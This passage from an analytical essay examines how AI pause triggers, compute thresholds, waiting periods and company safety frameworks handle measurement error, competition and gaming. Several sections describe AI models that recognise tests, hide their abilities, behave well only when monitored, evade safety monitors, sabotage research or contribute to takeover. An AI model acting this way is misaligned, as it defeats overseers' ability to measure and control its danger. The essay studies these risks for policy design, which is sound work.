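The cost-ratio rule then requires a margin of 0.74 doublings, or a factor of 1.7 in compute, so the new threshold would be about 2.3 × 10^25. Al Ramiah and colleagues also call for a substantial safety margin until the science of evaluations improves, though they don't calculate one.

Using evaluations to adjust the compute threshold has a practical advantage over using them to order the pause. A disputed score changes a general limit for future training runs, so testers do not have to judge one company's finished model while that company waits to use it. The compute threshold can also stop a run before a dangerous model exists.

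But with this method, the panel can detect an efficiency gain only after someone has trained a model that shows it. The panel may also miss the best evidence, because a small firm that reaches the reference capability with a tenth of the compute is below the threshold and may have no duty to report anything. The panel would need to test notable models on both sides of the threshold and find out how much compute each had used.

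Al Ramiah and colleagues also considered measuring memory speed and the speed of connections between chips, which affect how much of a cluster's theoretical power a developer can use. They would leave these measures for secondary checks because a clear trigger needs a simple measure. Including them would make the count of usable computation more accurate but would not account for changes in algorithms.

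Lifland and colleagues apply a similar idea to how a company divides its computing. In one of their options, a company must devote perhaps 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5% for everything else. Regulators would adjust the minimum shares based on government tests of leading models' capabilities. If models improved faster than intended, regulators could raise the 70% share, up to 100%, at which point development would stop.

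A regulator trying to control the speed of progress only needs to measure growth from one model to the next, so a constant error in the tests matters much less than it would if the regulator were checking whether a model had reached a 32-hour danger level.

### Tying the limit to safeguards

In a statement on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could change with confidence in safeguards and with human capabilities. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first test would concern monitoring, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have become more capable.

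Pachocki's earlier proposal has the same structure. Developers would keep to a first common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit.

Under such a rule, the danger level is the most capable model that the present safeguards can handle. Testers have to estimate both this level and the model's capability, so the margin must cover both errors, as it does for any uncertain danger level. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 0.7 doublings for capability and 1.0 for safeguards, the combined error is 1.22 doublings. At a cost ratio of 20 to 1, the margin is about 2.0 doublings, compared with 1.17 when the danger level is known exactly. If the best estimate is that safeguards can handle a 32-hour model, the trigger falls from 14.2 to 7.8 hours.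 (The 1.0 is an assumption, and no one has measured how far a safeguard's performance can be off in these units.)

| What changes | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.8 hours |
| The error in measuring capability halves | 9.4 hours |
| The error in measuring safeguards halves | 11.8 hours |
| Safeguards can handle models one doubling more capable | 15.6 hours |

In this example, testing the monitor more carefully helps more than testing the model more carefully. OpenAI's wording seems to allow for the last two changes in the table. Greater confidence in an unchanged safeguard reduces the margin, while a better safeguard raises the danger level.

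The errors in estimating the model's capability and the monitor's effectiveness may be correlated. A model that recognises tests might hide its abilities and also behave well whenever it detects a monitor, making itself look less capable and the monitor look more effective. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined error would be 1.48 doublings and the trigger would fall to about 5.8 hours. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to degrade further as models improve, which would make this combination more likely.

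### Safeguards that weaken as models improve

A monitor that works on today's model may fail on the next one. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours, capability doubles every 4 months, and safeguards can handle a horizon of up to 32 hours. If the safeguards stay equally effective, the model will reach their limit in 12 months. If the limit falls by half a doubling each time capability doubles, the model will reach it in 8 months, at 16 hours. If the limit instead rises by half a doubling each time, the model will reach it in two years, at 256 hours.

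A developer should test the safeguards on its most capable model and estimate how quickly they are getting better or worse. The developer must still extrapolate from these results, because the model that will cross the threshold does not yet exist. Testing a nearly finished model would shorten the extrapolation, but the developer would have done most of the training before learning whether the rule allowed the developer to finish it.

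With a concrete milestone, testers could at least calculate how much evidence they need. Suppose developers had to show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of sabotage attempts. Testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a miss to show this with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to show a miss rate below 0.1%. But the result would cover only the kinds of sabotage that testers had tried. A more capable model might find another kind, so the stated confidence level would overstate how confident anyone should be in the monitor.

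OpenAI's second reason for changing the limits, growth in human capabilities, adds another quantity to measure. If a task takes an expert 32 hours unaided and 8 hours with AI tools, a model that can just complete it has a horizon of 32 or 8 hours, depending on which time testers use. Using the aided time would lower the model's measured horizon by two doublings without changing what the model could do. This may be reasonable if the tools help people supervise AI, but a person who can write code four times as fast doesn't necessarily notice sabotage any better.

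### What the proposals leave open

Neither OpenAI text specifies the first limit. Pachocki does not propose stopping at the perplexities where he expects further transformative capabilities. The statement says only that perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, is the most promising basis for shared thresholds, despite weaknesses that include failing to capture the gains from written reasoning. Neither text says who would verify compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke its commitment. OpenAI acknowledges that applying the standards will inevitably require some judgement.

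These gaps may be understandable in an opening proposal, but developers would have to fill them before the limit could constrain anyone. If one developer required a monitor that caught 90% of sabotage and another required 99.9%, both could claim to be holding at the limit until monitoring was good enough. A developer that expected no penalty would also have little reason to disclose a failed test.

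Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation would have government agencies or licensed outside organisations test models, and would let regulators block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk was unacceptable. The proposals do not define "unacceptable". An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was more specific, according to Tech Trenches. It would have let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill defined the harm, but the judge would still have needed an estimate of how likely it was.

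Lifland supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He thinks this is still better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. But in the near term he prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research, which auditors can check without deciding whether a model is safe.

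### Comparing each model with the last

A waiting period avoids most of these judgements. Amodei proposes that a company that develops a significantly more capable frontier model should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. An agency could make the wait much longer. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times). Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt.

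A model sets off this relative trigger by being more capable than the previous frontier, so nobody has to know whether the dangerous horizon is 16 or 64 hours. Errors common to the new model and the previous frontier model also cancel out. With the correlation of 0.8 assumed earlier, the error in the comparison is 0.44 doublings, while for either model's absolute horizon it is 0.7.

An unnecessary two-week wait is far less disruptive than an unnecessary pause. A company could apply the wait to every new model and avoid measuring the difference in capability. The length of the wait can be exact even if the measurement of capability is poor.

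annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out a stricter version in which a company could use a new model only for safety testing during the wait.

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that stage.
2. It sends an auditor a hash of the checkpoint. This short fingerprint identifies the exact weights without revealing them.
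3. It tests the checkpoint for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90.
4. Only then may staff use that checkpoint for other work.

The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. It would also set an absolute minimum capability to exclude harmless models. In an emergency, such as a model already causing damage, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint to respond.

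Comparing each new model with the last one that completed a wait lets small improvements add up until one model triggers the rule. If the rule compared each model only with the one immediately before it, a developer could release ten successive models, each 0.2 doublings better than the last, and gain two doublings in total without any of them necessarily counting as substantially more capable.

Training would continue during the wait. annawang chose this because pausing training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and because algorithms would improve during the pause, allowing a jump in capability when training resumed. However, the developer may have a much more capable model by the time it finishes testing the first one.

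### What a relative trigger cannot detect

A waiting period does not establish that the old or the new model is safe. If the old model was already past the danger level, staff can keep using it while the new one is held back. The wait also ends on schedule whatever the testers find, unless the rule adds a condition. annawang lists such a condition as an option, but applying it would require the absolute judgement about safety that a fixed wait avoids.

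Comparison also fails when the error changes between models. If a new model is one doubling more capable than the old one but also hides one doubling more of its ability, testers will see no improvement. They may also see none when both models solve nearly every task in the test. Better prompts or software can also make an old model more capable without changing its weights, so a rule based on hashes of the weights would not detect the gain.

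Some dangers may appear only after the wait has ended. annawang cites problems that arise in swarms of agents, over long tasks or through a model's memory, and suggests lengthening the wait as models improve. The right wait depends on how long these failures take to appear, which developers may not know until they have missed some.

Enforcement is also difficult. A company must distinguish work that makes future models more capable from exempt safety work, yet the same improvement in training might do both. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself and that nobody has promised to verify the 14-day wait or publish a log of who used the new model. Amodei's essay suggests that an independent evaluator could judge where the line falls. In the terms used for pauses, a waiting period reduces estimation error but still allows considerable implementation error.

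### How much time a waiting period buys

During the wait, research continues with the best model whose own waiting period is over. In the running example, where capability doubles every four months, that model is not far behind.

| Wait | How far the model in use lags behind | Its time horizon compared with the newest model's |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.12 doublings | 92% |
| 60 days | 0.49 doublings | 71% |
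| 90 days | 0.74 doublings | 60% |
| 9 months | 2.25 doublings | 21% |

Lifland and colleagues tentatively suggest that companies be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research. This would hold back research much more than Anthropic's trial. They add that it would also delay when AI models become able to sabotage that research or align their successors with themselves.

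A fixed wait has more effect when progress speeds up. If capability doubled every month, a 14-day wait would leave researchers 0.46 doublings behind, and a 60-day wait two doublings behind. Tests on a fixed calendar, by contrast, become less protective as progress accelerates. The wait also limits how often each new model can help build the next, to at most six times a year with a 60-day wait and at most 26 times with a 14-day wait.

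The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate the resulting delays. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027, applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland considers the delays in both cases helpful but too small, and recommends a longer wait. In the model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining causes a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

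Gould and Bostock used the same forecasting model as Lifland and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are longer than the waits because slower research also postpones the models that would have sped up later research. They are still much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. These estimates broadly agree with Lifland's, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both depend on the same model of how AI speeds up research. Lifland also describes his figures as medians of wide distributions.

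Even a longer wait might not provide the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks very low risk requires. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, his colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose a direct cap on the computing that companies use to make models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19%, raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%, and also gives more to safety research.

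Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI progress driven by AI research, by a year. They think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to establish a more durable system. Like any other compute threshold, the cap would also become less restrictive as research became more efficient. If research became three times as efficient in a year, 15% of the same computing would accomplish as much as 45% had before, and a regulator would have to lower the cap to 5% to keep research at its original pace.

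## Commitment, discretion and gaming

A developer that can adjust its own trigger threshold can correct a mistake, but it can also raise the threshold to avoid an expensive pause. Outsiders may not be able to tell which it has done.

### Why a fixed threshold may hold better

With a fixed trigger of 14.2 hours, anyone who sees the test result can tell whether the developer has to pause. With an adaptive trigger, an outsider must also check the error estimate, the forecast and the allowance for weak elicitation, and most of that information comes from the developer. If the developer makes three defensible judgement calls that each raise the trigger by a quarter of a doubling, together they raise it to 23.9 hours and allow three more months of training. A fixed trigger is also easier to enforce, because the two sides can only dispute the score.

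In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a deeper reason to prefer rules to discretion. They showed that a policy can be best when a government announces it but not when the government has to act, even if nobody's goals have changed and no new facts have appeared. For example, a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain does best to announce that it will never pay for dams there. But once the plain is full of houses, the best policy is to protect them. People foresee this and build there anyway, so the government ends up paying for dams that it could have avoided if it had been unable to change its policy.

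A promise to pause can work in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's teams can prepare safeguards in advance at a cost of 1, but will do so only if the model cannot go ahead without them. If the model arrives before the safeguards are ready, pausing to build them costs 10, while continuing without them causes an expected loss of 6. A developer that is free to choose will continue. Its teams know this and don't prepare, so it loses 6. If the developer has bound itself to pause, the teams prepare in time and it loses only 1. The promise is valuable even though the developer would rather break it if the model arrived before the safeguards.

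The result depends on whether the safeguards can be ready in time. If the probability that they cannot is q, the binding promise has an average loss of 1 + 10q, which is less than 6 only when q is below 50%.

Anthropic's experience fits the argument. The company intended its Responsible Scaling Policy to be an "internal forcing function", and says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers against biological and chemical misuse. Its public log of the policy, kept since 2023, records no pause under the original commitment, as one would expect if the threat of a pause made its teams prepare. But Anthropic is assessing its own policy, and it might have built the classifiers anyway.

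### When the threshold is in the wrong place

People who set thresholds early know little about the systems those thresholds will govern. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that there is still no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of the most advanced AI.

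Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards once a model showed some ability to copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify the stricter standard. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing once a model can do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 has since been measured at 12 hours, and no model is known to have sustained itself outside human control. The revision therefore looks reasonable so far, although the attack on Hugging Face showed that autonomous models can do serious harm in other ways.

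A rule that seems arbitrary is also unlikely to last. Staff who think a pause is pointless will look for exceptions, and a company that cannot move its threshold by one doubling may abandon the whole rule. Anthropic kept its pause commitment for 29 months before replacing it.

### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, in which Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling outstripped its safety procedures. By May 2025, Anthropic had made the commitment explicit, writing in version 2.2 of the policy that in certain circumstances "we will pause training". Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, made any delay depend on the position of Anthropic's competitors.

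| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs stricter security, and that security is not ready | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and either has a clear lead or has strong evidence that all rivals at that level can show catastrophic risk is contained |
| What lets it continue | The required security is in place and is sufficient | If it leads: a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or the loss of its lead. If rivals are careful: safety at least as good as theirs |
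| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body | The same |

Here "highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The new commitments apply only when Anthropic has a clear lead or careful competitors, so they do not cover a close race against a careless rival. That may be the most dangerous situation, and Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

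Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had left it unsure whether models had crossed its thresholds, which weakened its case for action by others. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest safety standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require government help. If so, q in the calculation above is high, and promising to pause until the safeguards exist means promising to stop indefinitely.

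In a statement to Business Insider reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

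Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders consider it a broken commitment, and that some now think no company's safety commitments are worth anything. A commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the old policy was presented as unconditional, so making it depend on other companies was a massive change. But *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, written before the revision, had already argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause. The old policy partly supports both views. It plainly promised to pause, but it also let the chief executive approve interim measures instead, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was careless, and let the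 board rewrite the whole policy.

Competitive pressure explains more of the change than new evidence does. Anthropic did not claim that models had turned out less dangerous than it had thought. Its experience with ambiguous tests was real evidence, but uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is normally a reason to lower the trigger. Some of the pressure was also anticipated, since Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a responsible developer pauses while others move ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen.

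Under the cost-ratio rule, competition can justify raising the trigger, but removing it requires a much stronger claim, such as that pausing would be as dangerous as continuing.

Anthropic has kept revising its thresholds. In April 2026 it clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not to researchers' productivity. Models will probably double researchers' productivity first, since progress also depends on computing power, so Anthropic's reading is probably the one that triggers later. In May and July, Anthropic revised its thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated research, in both cases "to better track the threat model of concern". It publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, which at least lets outsiders see what changed.

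Both of Anthropic's pauses in 2026 came after it had dropped the commitment. The April version had stated that the company could still pause whenever it thought fit. Anthropic therefore used its discretion to pause twice when no threshold required it, although neither pause was long.

### Pause policies across the industry

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. It assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Pause policies were weak throughout, with four companies sharing the highest score of 50% and most of the others scoring 25% or less.

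- OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at critical thresholds but did not address withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about models it had released.
- Meta committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

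These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. Vagueness is still a serious fault in a trigger rule, because a firm promise to pause achieves little if nobody can say when it applies. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for stating capability thresholds in numbers.

Companies can also remove thresholds. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them, and in August it published a final framework without them. SaferAI reports no explanation from xAI. The timing suggests that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but the company may instead have decided that the tests were poor measures of danger. If xAI had published its reason and the evidence for it, outsiders could have judged whether the change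 was justified.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. SaferAI found that OpenAI's framework also allowed the company to judge its safeguards against competitors' practices.

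Version 3.0 reversed the default set by the footnote, under which Anthropic would keep its safeguards unless a rival was careless. In a new appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to delay only if its rivals are careful or well behind. The July version retains this appendix.

Under either promise, the least careful rival can determine whether the developer is bound. Suppose a developer has five rivals, and each independently has a 10% chance of lacking adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one lacks them is then 41%, and one is enough to release the developer from the old promise or, in a close race, to prevent the new one from applying. The developer must also judge its rivals' safeguards from outside, and it benefits from judging them harshly. If every company has such a clause, one company's mistake about another could lead them all to relax their safeguards.

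The appendix can also raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay.

These clauses are designed to let a company respond to competition without new evidence about danger. No developer has clearly invoked one, so it is unknown whether a company would do so only in the circumstances the clause describes. Publishing such a clause is still better than keeping it private, because the company then has to explain itself when it abandons its commitment.

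### Marginal risk and total risk

A marginal-risk baseline compares a new model with the models people can already use. The main objection is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose each generation of models makes a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed in planning a biological attack as the generation before. Each increase is below the ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic classed as acceptable in its 2025 planning trial. But a novice using the third generation is 3.4 times as likely to succeed as one without AI, and a novice using the fourth is 5.1 times as likely, which is past the level Anthropic classed as a significant additional risk.

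A fixed baseline avoids this. In version 2.2, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with its model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, to see how much risk the current generations of models were creating. It admitted that this comparison is hard in practice.

Meta's "uniquely enable" test has a related weakness. If two companies develop models with the same dangerous ability at about the same time, neither model uniquely enables the harm, and each company can cite the other's model to show this.

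Defenders of marginal baselines reply that withholding capabilities that are already available prevents little harm. This is a good argument about misuse. If nine out of ten attackers could switch to an equally capable model, a company that withheld its own would prevent at most a tenth of the attacks, while its honest customers would lose the benefits.

The reply is much weaker for accidents inside companies. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model. The chance that at least one does is 4.9%. If one developer stops, it falls to 3.9%, so stopping removes nearly all of that developer's 1% even though the other four continue. Even for misuse, the argument applies only to a company that cannot influence the others, because a regulator with power over all of them could restrict every equivalent model at once.

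Anthropic tried to address the objection in version 3.0. It must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument to continue, it must also describe its competitors' safeguards, the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Total risk could still rise, but if the reports are candid, it should no longer rise unnoticed.

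### Using noise to stay below the trigger

A developer can also leave the threshold alone and lower the score, most easily by eliciting the model's abilities poorly. Suppose a model solves a hard task in 20% of independent attempts. An attacker who can try eight times and recognise a success will succeed 83% of the time, so a single-attempt test greatly understates the danger.

In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including choosing the best of several attempts and letting the model reason in steps. It had disclosed the gaps in an internal report and thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Nothing suggests that it omitted the techniques on purpose. But weak elicitation produces the same low score whether it results from haste or strategy, and a model that recognises a test can lower the score further on its own.

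A developer can also game the trigger by choosing which test results to report. Suppose a model is exactly at the danger level of 32 hours and is tested on five independent task sets. If the developer reports only the lowest result, the reported score averages about 18 hours, and the chance that it falls below the 14.2-hour trigger rises from 4.8% to 22%. Another method is to repeat the test until a result falls below the trigger. With ten independent attempts, this model would have a 39% chance of passing at least once.

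The remedy is to count every result, for example by basing the rule on the average of all ten tests. The same model would then pass less than once in a million times, though the chance would be far higher if the tests shared errors. Medical researchers register trials before starting them so that they cannot hide unwelcome results. A developer could likewise register each evaluation with an outside body, including the tasks, the number of attempts and the treatment of failed runs.

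Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Until October 2024, its policy specified tests in advance and called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic replaced the preset tests with a duty to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new dangers and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each in advance. It replaced the 1% figure with a requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers. The new standard is closer to the real danger, but it is much harder for an auditor to check whether a company tried as hard as an attacker would than whether it spent 1% of its compute. If the developer committed to each round's tests shortly before the model was ready, it would keep most of the flexibility but could not choose the tests after seeing the results.

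### A revision procedure fixed in advance

A developer can commit to a procedure for changing the threshold instead of to a permanent number. The most promising version, parts of which exist, would tighten the threshold automatically on bad news and loosen it only on set dates, after outside review, with evaluators who gain nothing from a low score.

| Part | Nearest existing example | What is missing |
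|---|---|---|
| Automatic tightening | Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as past a threshold if it could not show otherwise | Neither the EU nor the Californian compute threshold falls automatically |
| Outside review before loosening | Anthropic's board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy | The Trust's consent is not required |
| Set review dates | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months; California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks yearly | Neither review has to reconsider whether a threshold is right |
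| Separate evaluators | External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports may have no financial interest in the company | Review is compulsory only for some reports, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer usually make the decision |

Fishery management is a better model for automatic tightening. The Pacific council lowers the permitted catch each year that a stock assessment goes without an update. An AI trigger threshold could likewise fall each month without a new test, so that delaying tests would hurt the developer instead of helping it.

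Tightening and loosening are treated differently because a miss does more harm than a false alarm, 20 times as much in the running example. Suppose a false alarm means a needless six-month pause, and an outside review takes two months. If the loosening turns out to be justified, the review has done a third as much harm as a false alarm. The review is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a miss by more than 1.7 percentage points. A review that cannot find mistakes would not achieve this, so the reviewers' access matters.

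Outside evaluators' access is improving but remains incomplete. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host evaluators with employee-like access, but thezvi writes that they have not fully done so, partly to protect their intellectual property. SaferAI found that none of the 12 frameworks included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

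A further rule would allow a looser standard to apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. This would help in cases where a threshold changed just as it began to matter. In May 2025, the month in which Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that those safeguards had to withstand. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. That may be right, but this rule would have removed any doubt about the motive. The drawback is that a company might have to follow, for one more model, a threshold it knew to be wrong.

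No procedure in a voluntary policy can stop the company from replacing the policy, as Anthropic's board was entitled to do in February 2026. Law could make that harder. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and publicly justify any material change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. That is about half of what METR allowed for a single round of tests in 2024, and the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The fine also penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it. As thezvi points out, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the promises a court can enforce may not be the ones it presents as its main commitments.
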